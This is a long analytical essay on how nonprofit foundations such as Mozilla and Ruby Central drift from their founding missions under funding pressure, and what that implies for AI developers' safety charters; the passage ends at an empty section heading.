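# How founding missions change in open-source and crypto foundations when money arrives, and what that suggests about AI safety charters

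## What foundations promise and what can hold them to it

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on. A blockchain is a ledger that many separate computers keep by following a common protocol, with no single owner in charge. Both kinds of project need somebody to sign contracts, own the name and pay the bills. Often a foundation does this. A foundation here means a nonprofit that holds assets, money or authority on behalf of a software project or protocol.

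Many foundations began with a founding mission, in which the founders wrote down their purpose and principles, and later came to depend on money from sponsors, customers, investors or the holders of a crypto token. Some kept their principles when the money came and some did not. Two developers of artificial intelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since written safety charters, made up of mission statements, safety policies and corporate rules meant to protect both. The foundations' history is some evidence of how likely such promises are to be kept.

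A foundation's power comes mostly from the assets and contracts it holds. *Open Source Is Not One Thing* (Ouf and Hussein, 2026) defines a foundation-governed project as one under a vendor-neutral nonprofit that owns the trademark and intellectual property and enforces neutral rules, so that competing firms can work on the same code. Members' dues and corporate sponsorship pay for the foundation. It may also hold the domains from which people download the software, a treasury of money or tokens, and some developers' employment contracts.

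A foundation can also keep a project going when the company behind it fails. Governor's *Open Source Foundations Considered Helpful* gives the example of Flux, a deployment tool hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. When Weaveworks, the company behind Flux, went out of business in early 2024, the foundation helped rally other companies to support the project, and a British firm hired one of the maintainers. Governor adds that foundations do not supply revenue for the companies whose staff write the code.

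### Legal forms and the ban on distributing profits

A US charity gets its tax exemption from section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. It must operate exclusively for listed purposes, including charity, science and education, and none of its net earnings may go to a "private shareholder or individual". A trade association, exempt under section 501(c)(6), faces the same ban on paying out profits but has a different purpose. The IRS, the US tax agency, calls it a business league, meaning an association of people with a common business interest, and requires it to work to improve conditions in one or more lines of business. So a trade association that follows the wishes of its paying members may be doing its job, while a charity that did the same could be drifting from its mission.

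Lawyers call the forbidden payout inurement. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) explains that it occurs when an insider uses their position to take the organisation's earnings. Whether someone is an insider depends on their actual control, not their job title. Any inurement disqualifies the organisation from tax exemption, and insiders who receive more than they gave in return owe a separate tax. A second rule, on private benefit, also covers outsiders but allows benefits that are incidental to the public purpose.

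The ban stops founders from paying themselves dividends, but most mission drift can happen without breaking it. Insiders may still draw reasonable pay and sell things to the charity at a fair price. The charity may also take nearly all its income from one sponsor, set itself a target for user numbers, or replace its entire board.

A Swiss foundation, such as the Ethereum Foundation, is a fund of assets that a founder dedicates to a purpose, and it has no shareholders. The board cannot change the purpose by itself, and under Article 84 of the Swiss Civil Code, a public supervisor must ensure that the assets serve it. Donors, creditors, beneficiaries, the founder and past or present board members can complain to the supervisor if they have an interest in how the foundation is run.

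A nonprofit can also own a company that runs the commercial business, as Mozilla does with the maker of the Firefox browser. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the Carlsberg Foundation as an older example. Such firms are fairly common in Europe and rare in the United States, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, and scholars disagree about how well the structure lasts. It seems to help if the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the firm's managers and feel strongly that they are the firm's owners, but these two conditions may be hard to combine.

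The public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that OpenAI's operating company took, is a for-profit company and can pay dividends. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Enforcement is weak because directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries and only stockholders can sue over the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the threshold is $2 billion of stock, so a stock market listing would greatly increase the number of people who could sue.

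In July 2026 Delaware Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors do not have to seek the highest price when control of the company changes hands, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash and had accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the board had not looked hard enough for a better deal, and Cook dismissed the suit. The ruling allows a PBC board to put its purpose ahead of price but does not require it to.

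### Four routes of drift

Mission drift is a lasting departure from an organisation's founding mission in what it does or promises, whether or not anyone announces it. It can happen in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

The most obvious pressure on a foundation is dependence on one funder. If a foundation could not replace a sponsor's money before its reserves ran out, its board has reason to avoid anything that might make the sponsor leave, even if the sponsor never asks it to. For example, a foundation that gets 80% of its income from one cloud company might shelve a plan to publish security ratings because that company would get a bad rating.

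*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers the nearest thing to a theory of this with its "superstakeholder", an employee or supplier who has a large stake in a company's future profits and also provides something it cannot run without. Superstakeholders have more leverage than ordinary shareholders because they can stop the work by leaving. A foundation's sponsor usually owns no stake in it but has the same power to leave. The sponsor's share of the foundation's income is only a rough guide to that power. A sponsor who gives 30% and can't be replaced probably has more power than one who gives 60% when three rivals are ready to replace it. This explanation would be weaker if the foundation had defied its main sponsor on something the sponsor cared about, or if foundations with many small donors had made the same change at the same time.

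Goal displacement is the replacement of a purpose by the number that once measured it. For foundations the number is usually a growth metric, such as users, revenue, transactions or token price. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has the most careful account of one version, "value capture". For Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, it has three conditions:

- a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming;
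- their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified or quantified;
- that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant area.

A foundation for private messaging might start counting installations and, two years later, upload its users' address books because that raises the count.

Nguyen does not count a group as captured if it uses a number as a stand-in for its real purpose, checks the number against that purpose and drops it when the two diverge. A group that merely responds to rewards is not necessarily captured either. After a US magazine began ranking law schools, schools that ignored the rankings lost donations and applicants, so administrators may have chased rank without changing their own values. Many students, however, came to care about the rank itself. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer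 case of capture, because governments competed to climb it although a higher place brought no concrete reward. The practical test is whether people would keep chasing the number if the reward disappeared. Evidence that they overrule the number when it conflicts with the mission counts against capture.

The variety Nguyen calls application capture matters especially for charters. People keep the mission statement and describe their values in the same words, but day to day they interpret those words according to the metric.

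Selection can change a foundation's mission without anyone changing their mind. People leave, and once money arrives, those who choose their successors look for skills in fundraising, partnerships and growth. Suppose a foundation fills five of its seven board seats with candidates who have "experience of scaling", and those five outvote the two veterans to approve a licence that the old board would have refused. If the veterans had also voted for it, selection would be a poor explanation.

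Board selection can also preserve a mission. Hart and Zingales observe that charitable foundations whose boards choose like-minded successors mostly stay faithful to the founder, with the Ford Foundation as an exception. They explain that charities mainly decide whom to fund, where taste matters more than competence. In a business, a board that nobody can remove may keep bad managers in place. A foundation that has to ship working software is perhaps more like a business than a charity in this respect.

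The last route, Hart and Zingales's "amoral drift", concerns companies with many small shareholders, and it works even if most of those shareholders are decent people. In the model a company can act "clean" or "dirty". Dirty earns more but does damage *d* to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0 and 1, but only when he or she feels responsible for the decision. In a vote, a shareholder chooses clean if

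profit (clean) > profit (dirty) − λ*d*.

In the paper's example, the clean option earns $100 and does no harm, while the dirty option earns $150 and does $60 of damage. Anyone whose λ is above 5/6 votes for the clean option.

Suppose a bidder arrives who cares only about money. Investors expect the company to stay clean, so it is worth $100. The bidder offers $120 and announces that after a successful bid anyone who held out will get $110. One small shareholder's choice will almost certainly not decide the matter, so shareholders don't feel responsible for the outcome and consider only the price. If the bid succeeds, $120 beats $110. If it fails, the seller can buy back in at $100. Everybody sells, including people who would have voted to keep the company clean. The bidder then turns the company dirty, which raises its value to $150, and makes $30. Nobody buys a dirty company to clean it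 up, because they would have to pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. A listed company that has always refused to sell its users' data might therefore start selling it, because its directors expect a less scrupulous bidder to buy the company otherwise.

Hart and Zingales concede that this route has narrowed. Delaware court decisions have made the low second price difficult or impossible, and "poison pills", which make a hostile stake ruinously expensive, in effect force a bidder to win a vote. The remaining pressure comes from directors who believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. It would count against the theory if small shareholders regularly turned down good offers from bidders they disapproved of, or if companies with strong takeover defences drifted as fast as those without. The theory also depends on how shareholders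 reason. According to ProMarket, an economics site, the drift follows if they judge an act by its consequences alone, but a shareholder who asked what would happen if everyone sold might refuse to sell.

Competition complicates the question further. If a dirty rival would otherwise take the whole market, a company might do less damage by staying in it and acting dirty itself. Hart and Zingales ask whether that would be acceptable but do not answer.

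A plain foundation has no shares to buy, so this mechanism does not directly apply to it. The mechanism becomes relevant once the foundation owns part of a company with outside shareholders, or converts into one. Crypto token holders may be in a position similar to that of small shareholders, though the model was not designed for them.

### Safeguards, and when one has held

A structural safeguard is a legal, technical or organisational arrangement that makes mission drift hard even for leaders who want it. Most are one of six types.

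- The wording of a charter, meaning any document in which an organisation binds itself to principles, enforceable or not. Hart and Zingales doubt that wording does much in companies. Judges already defer to boards on business decisions, and a mission is harder to measure than a profit.
- The design of the board: who appoints directors, for how long, and who can remove them. Staggered terms and shares with extra votes belong here. All of it depends on the people who end up in the seats.
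- Ownership of assets and trademarks by a separate body, so that whoever runs the business cannot sell the name or the domain. This gives no protection against the owner.
- An outside veto, the power of a body that gains nothing from a deal to block it. That body can be a regulator or a contract partner. For a US nonprofit, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the board's duties, so a great deal depends on whether one public official takes an interest.
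- Exit by forking, where dissenters copy the code or split the network and carry on under their own control. They get the code but not the name or the money. Governor, whose firm has clients on both sides of several such disputes, thinks forks do best where outsiders already wrote much of the code and a large company backs them.
- Diversified funding, so that no single payer can sink the foundation by leaving. It takes years to build, and twenty sponsors from one industry may all want the same thing.

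The existence of these safeguards doesn't prove that they work. A safeguard has held only if someone with money and a motive pushed against it and the principle survived. If nobody has pushed, it is untested. In the MPower ruling, the PBC form protected the directors from stockholders who wanted a better price, but nobody was trying to make the company give up on international students, so the case didn't test whether the form protects the mission.

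This standard can undervalue deterrents, since a poison pill that no bidder dares to trigger may be working perfectly and still count as untested. That is a real drawback, but a looser standard would give credit to every clause that nobody has looked at since the founders signed it. Survival can also mislead, because a sponsor may lose interest or run out of cash, in which case the safeguard deserves no credit.

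Not every change is drift. Foundations are allowed to amend their rules because no founder can foresee everything, according to a chapter on Swiss supervision in *Philanthropy*. Under Article 86 of the Swiss Civil Code, a public authority may rewrite a foundation's purpose at the request of the board or the supervisor, but only if the old purpose has changed so much in meaning or effect that the foundation has "plainly become estranged from the founder's intentions". The reason for the change must therefore be loyalty to the founder. Article 86a lets founders themselves request a new purpose if the charter reserved that right and ten years have passed, but a charitable purpose must stay charitable.

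A similar test can work for other foundations. A revision to the mission is legitimate if its supporters can justify it from the original purpose without mentioning the budget, and if they used a procedure that existed before the money arrived. The case for the revision is stronger if someone who gained nothing from it had to agree. The test is hardest to apply when the foundation would otherwise close, because survival may be the only way to serve the original purpose, but any board drifting from that purpose would also use survival as its excuse.

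The surviving evidence favours open conflict. When directors resign, sponsors make threats or developers fork a project, people publish letters, and reporters and courts keep records. People rarely publish open letters about gradual changes, such as a hiring profile that shifts over six years or a user count that slowly becomes the first item at every meeting. Selection and value capture are therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest. The known cases also come disproportionately from organisations where somebody was willing to object.

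## Mozilla: a charity that lives on search advertising

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has depended on one customer, Google, for most of its existence. The arrangement is unusually easy to study because Mozilla's finance chief had to explain it in court after the US government sued Google for monopolising search.

Former Netscape engineers and other open-source developers set up the Mozilla Foundation, a charity, in 2003. In 2004 it released Firefox as an alternative to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which then had a monopoly in the US browser market. In 2005 it formed the Mozilla Corporation, which it wholly owns, to run the commercial side. The Foundation now has several such businesses, which Mozilla describes as having a "double bottom line", meaning they should serve the mission and make money for the charity.

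In a brief to the court, Mozilla (2025) described the Mozilla Manifesto as setting out ten principles for an open, innovative, civil and competitive internet. It wrote that it collects little user data because it believes "privacy is fundamental to a healthy internet", and that it aims to help people control their experience online. Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Foundation and once ran the Corporation, testified that Mozilla would not sign an exclusive agreement with Google and insisted that Firefox users be free to choose another search engine.

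### Where the money comes from

Google pays Mozilla a share of what it earns from searches made through Firefox. Mozilla's accounts list such income as royalties. The table gives royalties and net assets (what the group owns minus what it owes) in millions of dollars for selected years.

| Year | Royalties | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 306 | 255 |
| 2014 | 323 | 267 |
| 2021 | 528 | 1,054 |
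| 2022 | 510 | 1,198 |
| 2023 | 495 | 1,336 |

The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014*, those for 2021 and 2022 from the foundation's 2022 accounts, and those for 2023 from its 2023 accounts. Royalties fell by about 6% between 2021 and 2023 but were still more than seven times subscription and advertising income combined. Subscriptions and advertising brought in $64.8 million in 2023, down from $75.7 million in 2022, so the income that might have reduced Mozilla's dependence on search was shrinking faster than search income.

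The charity's own budget is small by comparison. In 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from its companies and $7.8 million in donations and grants, according to Mozilla, and it spent $26 million on grants, fellowships, campaigns and research. Donations of that size could not pay for a browser. Firefox had a little over 200 million monthly users in 2025. Divided by that number, the royalties Mozilla's companies earned in 2023 come to roughly $2.50 per user, and the Foundation's donations and grants to about four cents.

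Eric Muhlheim, the Corporation's chief financial officer, testified in 2025 that Firefox brings in about 90% of the Corporation's revenue. Mozilla also told the court that a ban on Google's payments would eliminate about 85% of its annual US revenue. Because the second percentage covers only US revenue, multiplying the two does not give Google's share of the total. The proposed ban covered Google's payments for users worldwide, so Mozilla could have lost much more than the US figure.

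### What losing Google would have cost

Mozilla has tried to leave Google once. In 2014 it made Yahoo the default search engine for Firefox users in the US, hoping to encourage competition in search, and it obtained a guaranteed minimum payment because of the risk. Users complained, some changed the setting or left Firefox, and searches fell. When Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla ended the contract and went back to Google. Searches and revenue then rose again. In an internal document that became a trial exhibit, Mozilla staff later wrote that the risk had "harmed Firefox and left Mozilla in a weaker position".

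In an experiment in 2021 and 2022, Mozilla made Microsoft's Bing the default search engine for some users without asking them. Of these users, 35.5% switched away, most of them to Google. The other 64.5% kept Bing, but they accounted for a much smaller share of searches and advertising clicks than those who went back to Google. The users who left Bing apparently earned Mozilla the most money.

A ban on Google's payments would therefore have left Mozilla with two poor options. It could keep Google as the default without being paid, and be left with about $15 of every $100 it earned in the United States. Or it could switch to Bing and be paid by Microsoft, but its most active searchers would switch back to Google and earn it nothing. Microsoft could also offer a smaller share of revenue without Google to outbid. Mozilla spent five months estimating the loss from a switch to Bing. The public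 version of its brief omits the result, but Mozilla considered it an underestimate because the analysis covered only desktop computers in the US and assumed that Microsoft would not cut its rate.

Muhlheim told the court that losing the search money could start "a downward spiral of usage" and eventually put Firefox out of business. Mozilla was also concerned about Gecko, the browser engine inside Firefox, which turns a web page's code into the text and images on the screen. The only other major engines belong to Apple and Google. Mozilla argued in a post about the testimony that without the money it might have to cut support for Gecko, and that websites would then have little reason to work with any engine but Apple's and Google's.

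Mozilla had an obvious interest in making the damage look large, and it designed the studies itself. But it gave up on Yahoo years before the lawsuit, when it had nothing to gain in court by doing so. Its reserves are a better reason for doubt, because its net assets at the end of 2023 equalled about 2.7 years of royalties. Mozilla could probably have kept Firefox going for some time without Google, although not all of those assets are cash. It is much less clear what would have replaced the money by the time the reserves ran out.

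### The court allows the payments, for now

Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. The government then asked him to prohibit nearly all payments to companies that distribute Google's search engine. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), he accepted that a ban might help competition, because the payments give phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies a strong incentive to stay with Google. But he refused to impose one "at this time". He reasoned that the companies receiving the money could suffer badly, quoting Muhlheim on the danger to Firefox, and that consumers might face higher prices and less innovation. He also thought that AI companies now had enough capital to compete with Google for distribution.

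Mehta did impose a six-year ban on exclusive contracts. Google may pay for default placement, but it cannot make its payments conditional on a distributor keeping Google's products in place for more than a year. In *Defending an open web*, Mozilla welcomed the added flexibility, which should make it easier to change search engines. The one-year limit probably also makes Mozilla's income harder to predict.

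A ban is still possible. Mehta wrote that he would reconsider one if competition did not recover, and the government has appealed against his refusal. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), dated 21 October, the US Department of Justice argues that he considered hardship to third parties too early. It says a judge must first establish which remedies would restore competition, and may weigh such hardship only when choosing among those remedies. It cites a 1961 Supreme Court decision that put an effective remedy ahead of the losses of innocent stockholders. It adds that a monopolist's partners can become dependent on its payments, so protecting them may give the most successful monopolists the weakest remedies.

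Mozilla has told the appeals court that a ban could force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026). Its case for an exemption is fairly strong. Mozilla had told the trial court that independent browsers supply only 2.3% of Google's US search traffic, and that the government's own economist expected just 0.6% of Google's market share to move if the ban covered them. Exempting them would therefore do little harm to search competition. The position is still awkward for a charity whose browser began as an answer to Microsoft's monopoly and which now has to defend its right to take money from another monopolist, Google.

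There is less evidence that Google's money made Mozilla defer to Google. Firefox blocks known trackers by default, which hinders advertisers, and Mozilla has publicly criticised YouTube and the privacy labels in Google's app store. Depending on Google seems instead to have given Mozilla a reason to look for new income before the old income disappeared.

### The move into advertising

Mozilla bought Anonym, a company that helps brands measure and improve their advertising without passing data about individual users to advertising platforms, in 2024. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, explained the wider plan in a statement that OSNews reproduced. Firefox would remain the core. "Privacy-respecting advertising" would bring in money in the near term, open-source AI would keep Mozilla's technology relevant in the medium term, and online fundraising would attract more supporters over the long run.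 Surman wrote that Mozilla's "impact and survival" depended on doing all of this while strengthening Firefox.

The OSNews writer who reproduced the statement thought it was the wrong direction, arguing that nobody can make a good browser while earning money from online advertising because that business creates pressure to allow certain ads and obstruct ad blockers. The writer admitted having no better answer, since donations are unreliable and people do not pay for browsers. One reader argued that the original mistake was made in 2005, when the charity began to depend on the browser for support instead of supporting it.

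Mozilla replies that it accepts lower income in exchange for privacy. Government lawyers had suggested that Mozilla could imitate another independent browser company with a larger advertising business. Muhlheim answered that many of that company's practices were inconsistent with how Mozilla works. An internal strategy paper also mentioned concerns about the rival's data privacy and advised against copying everything it did. Both are decent evidence that the mission still limited what Mozilla would do for money, though Mozilla also had a legal reason to insist that advertising could not replace its income from Google.

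### The promise never to sell data

On 25 February 2025 Mozilla introduced terms of use for Firefox that gave it a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use information people typed or uploaded through the browser. Around the same time, it deleted a statement from its website that Firefox did not sell personal data, which was followed by "That's a promise", according to the research firm Forrester. After protests, Mozilla rewrote the licence within days but did not restore the promise.

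| Subject | Earlier wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Selling personal data | "Nope. Never have, never will." | Mozilla does not sell data "in the way that most people think about" selling it |
| Purpose of the licence | "to help you navigate, experience, and interact with online content" | "for the purpose of doing as you request with the content you input" |

The revised licence is clearer. It gives Mozilla no ownership of what people enter and ties the use of that content to what they ask the browser to do. It also lets Mozilla process data as its Firefox Privacy Notice describes, so users' protection depends partly on a separate document that Mozilla writes.

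Mozilla said it had dropped the blanket promise because some places define "sell" more broadly than most people would. Its main example was California's privacy law (Dataconomy, 2025). Mozilla shares some data with partners for optional advertisements on Firefox's new-tab page and sponsored suggestions in the search bar. It says it first combines the data and removes anything that identifies a person. On this account, Mozilla had made its language more careful without changing its behaviour.

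Many users were unconvinced. One wrote on Mozilla's own forum that the explanation was a cop-out and that even the legal definition Mozilla considered too broad was "more than fair". This is a good objection, because if an ordinary user would regard the sharing as a sale, the legal definition was right and Mozilla's promise had been misleading. Mozilla could also have kept the promise by stopping the sharing.

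Another critic, Bill Fitzgerald, whose criticism appears in *Mozilla’s New Terms of Service and Updated Privacy Policy*, argued that Mozilla was building advertising and AI tools, that such tools need data, and that people should read the new terms with that in mind. The timing fits his argument but is only circumstantial evidence, and neither the old nor the new wording settles what Mozilla might want the data for.

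Mozilla changed its promise, which is mission drift whether or not its data practices also changed. One test of such a change is whether supporters can justify it without mentioning the budget, and this one does badly, since Mozilla said it shared data with partners to make Firefox "commercially viable". The money at stake was also modest, as subscriptions and advertising together earned about an eighth as much as royalties in 2023. In Mozilla's defence, losing Firefox would harm privacy on the web more than sharing aggregated data, and staying dependent on Google makes that loss more likely. That defence is reasonable if advertising ever earns enough to replace a good part of Google's money, which it was not close to doing by 2023.

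### AI and the search for more users

Mozilla had already committed $30 million to research on trustworthy AI through a company, Mozilla.ai, and AI has since become central to how it describes itself. In its 2025 annual report, Mozilla describes its spending as an investment in a "rebel alliance" against the large AI companies, and Surman writes that the alternative to "Big AI" should be open and decentralised. By August 2026, Mozilla's home page advertised tools for businesses and developers who build with AI, next to a video on why Firefox lets people turn AI off.

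Firefox's AI-powered Smart Window, still in beta testing, gained web search and automatic tab grouping in August (Mendes, 2026, *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more*). An outside company, Exa, now powers Smart Window's AI answers. Firefox also added Startpage as a built-in search option in five European countries (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). These partnerships give Mozilla more suppliers, but they reduce its dependence on Google only if they also bring in substantial money.

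Firefox once had 32% of the US desktop browser market. Forrester cites estimates from different sources that put its overall share at 2.9% in October 2024 and 4% in January 2025. The low share is itself a problem because many web developers test their sites only in browsers with at least 2% of users, and Firefox had already fallen below that level in the yearly figures for US government websites. As fewer developers test in Firefox, more sites break in it and more users leave.

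*Firefox Redesign Targets Broader Audience As Mozilla Pushes Beyond Privacy-Focused Users* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Mozilla began releasing a redesigned Firefox in September 2026 to attract people outside its traditional base of privacy and open-web supporters. This could be the start of goal displacement, but Mozilla's mission gives it a good reason to want more users, since a browser that web developers ignore can't protect anyone's privacy. A better test will come when a feature that attracts users also requires more of their data. The option to turn AI off is mildly encouraging, because it lets people refuse something Mozilla has invested in heavily.

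### What charity ownership could and could not do

The ban on distributing profits meant that nobody could take Mozilla's reserves out as dividends. The Corporation also had no outside shareholders who might sell it to the highest bidder, so any buyer would have needed the Foundation's agreement. That protection has not been tested, unless somebody made an offer in private.

The Foundation's sole ownership did not stop the Corporation from relying on Google, and it may have made the reliance worse by limiting how the Corporation could raise money. A company with outside investors could have sold shares to fund an attempt at independence. The Corporation could do so only if the Foundation gave up sole ownership, so it had to rely on revenue and savings. This limit mattered only if investors would have backed a browser with a shrinking market share, which is doubtful.

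The privacy promise had no structural safeguard. Mozilla could delete it from a web page without asking its users, a regulator or a court. Users could complain, which did improve the licence, or they could leave. Firefox's source code remains under an open licence, and the new terms cover only the ready-to-run version that Mozilla distributes. Developers unhappy with earlier additions to Firefox had already made forks such as LibreWolf and Zen. These forks cannot use the Firefox name, and they still depend on Firefox's browser engine, Gecko, so people who switch to LibreWolf to avoid Mozilla's advertising still use software that Google's search payments help to maintain.

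## Ruby Central: a small nonprofit and its largest sponsor

Mozilla could have operated on its reserves for some time if Google had stopped paying. Ruby Central, a much smaller US charity, was less able to risk losing a sponsor. It runs the main download service for the Ruby programming language, and in September 2025 it locked out people who had maintained Ruby's packaging tools for years. Several of them believe it did so to keep funding from its largest sponsor, the e-commerce company Shopify.

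### The service and the tools

Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems. The RubyGems tool installs them, and Bundler makes sure a project gets gem versions that work together. Both normally download from RubyGems.org, which hosts more than 175,000 packages, according to Wintermeyer's *Final Word*. RubyGems and Bundler are open-source programs, while RubyGems.org is a service with servers, bills and users' personal data.

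David Alan Black and Chad Fowler formed Ruby Central in 2001 to organise events, and it has helped to pay for RubyGems.org from the beginning, though volunteers did most of the work. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, a nonprofit that the developer André Arko had set up to fund work on Bundler. Brockmeier (2025) explains in *The RubyGems.org takeover* that the merger left Ruby Central as the only body paying people to run the service, but the agreement did not give it control of RubyGems or Bundler. Ruby Central therefore had a good claim to the service, but it was only a funder of those two tools, even though it paid several of their maintainers.

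In practice the two overlapped. The code for both was in one account on GitHub, a website where developers store and edit code, and people with enough rights in that account could also change the live service.

### A donation "without strings"

In 2022 Shopify promised Ruby Central $1 million over four years, plus some of its engineers' time. The nonprofit called this "a donation without strings" and wrote that Shopify would get no special access to its decisions. In the same announcement, it described its mission as supporting the Ruby community "in its entirety".

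Shopify funded Ruby Central, and one of its employees, Ufuk Kayserilioglu, had joined the nonprofit's board by January 2024 (Shopify, 2024). Kayserilioglu also sat on the three-person committee that oversaw the open-source budget. The developer Brandon Weaver had warned in 2023 that Ruby's biggest weakness was its reliance on Shopify (*In Favor of Ruby Central Memberships*).

Ruby Central's open-source programme had a $1.4 million budget for 2025 and had not fully funded it by June. Grants had supplied about 62% of the funding and were running out, and conferences no longer paid for this work. Then Sidekiq, a company that makes software for running Ruby tasks in the background, withdrew its funding of $250,000 a year because Ruby Central had invited David Heinemeier Hansson to speak at its last RailsConf, in July. Hansson created Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites,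 and his political posts had angered many Ruby developers. He also sits on Shopify's board.

The money lost from Sidekiq was about 18% of the year's budget. Shopify's gift also averaged $250,000 a year, so Drapper's *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* probably exaggerates in calling Ruby Central almost entirely dependent on Shopify. But the grants were ending, and Arko counts only two major sponsors, one of which had just left. Ruby Central had accepted the loss of Sidekiq's money over a speaker, which left it with much more to fear from losing Shopify's.

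### September 2025

Arko gave up his paid advisory role in June over Hansson's invitation, but remained a maintainer and stayed on the paid on-call rota. In August Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer, gave notice. On 25 August Arko announced rv, a tool that might one day replace both RubyGems and Bundler. Giddins was on the team.

On 9 September Hiroshi Shibata, a RubyGems maintainer, made Marty Haught an owner of the GitHub account and took owners' rights away from Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde. Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, had asked for the change, though not so soon. On 14 September Emde proposed written rules for governing the projects. The next day Shibata restored the three maintainers' rights, and Haught remained an owner.

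The board voted on 18 September to end Arko's and Giddins's access to the service and the code. Haught then removed four people from the GitHub account, including Emde and David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor. He apologised within the hour, writing that he had meant only to reduce their rights and that the board had forced him to act because of legal risk. Later that day Kayserilioglu removed access from fifteen more developers, nearly all of them inactive for years. The exception, Ellen Dash, published an account the next day, called the events a "hostile takeover" and resigned. In all, six paid contributors left, including Arko and Giddins.

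On 17 October Ruby Central handed the RubyGems and Bundler repositories to the Ruby core team, led by the language's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto. Ruby Central kept RubyGems.org. By then former maintainers had launched a rival, gem.coop. *Ruby Central Faces Backlash After Publishing Incident Timeline on RubyGems Access Dispute* (Gooding, 2025) describes it as a community-run mirror of RubyGems.

### Two accounts of the same vote

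Drapper, a developer who worked at Shopify until 2022, spoke to about a dozen people involved and published the main case against Ruby Central. The fullest reply came from Richard Schneeman, a volunteer who joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the lock-out and became its only member. Schneeman's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) draws on interviews, internal messages and GitHub's access logs.

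| Question | Drapper and former maintainers | Ruby Central and Schneeman |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the board act? | Shopify threatened to stop its funding | The service needed better security, and two people with access were leaving |
| Did a sponsor set the terms? | Yes, and Shopify wanted Arko out | No, the board acted independently |
| Who was responsible for the tools? | The maintainers, on the community's behalf | Ruby Central, since the 2021 merger |
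| What was rv? | Another open-source project | A competing venture that Ruby Central did not know about |
| Why did four people lose all access? | Ruby Central deliberately removed them a second time | Haught misunderstood GitHub's settings |

Freedom Dumlao, who sat on the board, supplied the best evidence that money influenced the vote. He wrote that Ruby Central had less than 24 hours to put controls in place or lose the funding that kept the service online. He felt that voting no would "start the process of shutting down Ruby Central". He did not name the funder. On 30 September the executive director, Shan Cureton, wrote that financial support "was NOT conditioned on taking these steps". The two statements are difficult to reconcile, and Dumlao had less reason to invent his, because it embarrassed the board he belonged to.

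The claim that Shopify set the condition is less well supported. Drapper relies on anonymous sources and admits not knowing how each director voted or whether other companies took part. Arko told Brockmeier he had heard directly that sponsors had required his removal, and Rodríguez wrote of being told that Ruby Central would remove maintainers to keep Shopify's funds. Another maintainer, Josef Šimánek, writing as simi (2025) in *Why I leave Ruby Central*, confirmed Drapper's reporting on Ruby Central through several sources of his own. But Jean Boussier, who had recently left Shopify after friction with its chief executive, asked two former colleagues, and they said Shopify had never threatened to pull or withhold funding. Wintermeyer, in *Who owns an open source project?*, calls the reports of an ultimatum unsubstantiated. Shopify may well have made the threat, but nobody has published a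 document or named a witness who heard Shopify make it.

Schneeman's best evidence is the timing. One of Drapper's sources said that long-term funding was offered at the Rails World conference on 4 and 5 September in return for removing certain maintainers. But Haught had already written to the committee on 26 August that he was planning on "accelerating removing André". Schneeman interviewed five people who attended a meeting at the conference and concluded that the outcome would have been the same without the meeting. This shows that Ruby Central had its own reasons to part with Arko. It doesn't rule out earlier pressure from Shopify, which other sources described to Drapper. Schneeman also doesn't discuss the deadline that Dumlao reported.

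Some of Ruby Central's reasons were good. In July Arko and Giddins began writing rv without telling Ruby Central, although Arko had edited its 2025 plan for a similar tool in January. In August Arko offered to cover on-call work for free in exchange for the service's access logs, which contain users' internet addresses. The work cost $48,000 a year and Ruby Central was short of money, but it turned the offer down to protect users' privacy, as Haught had advised. According to Schneeman, Arko later offered to leave quietly in return for a licence to resell the logs. Arko has said he has no interest in personal data, "commercially or otherwise".

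The security argument is weaker as a defence of taking over the tools. Ruby Central had reason to worry about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches many users by tampering with software they all rely on, and it had no checklist for removing a departing employee's access. But Drapper, who saw a recording of the maintainers' call with Haught on 17 September, reports that nobody objected to restrictions on the service itself. The maintainers also suggested that Ruby Central copy the code it needed into its own account. Separating out the private parts would have taken work, but it would have secured the service without taking over the tools. The lock-out was aimed chiefly at Arko, yet it closed off the code and left him with access to the servers. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) reports that on 30 September, twelve days after the vote, he told Ruby Central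 he could still get into the live service.

### Ruby Central in 2026

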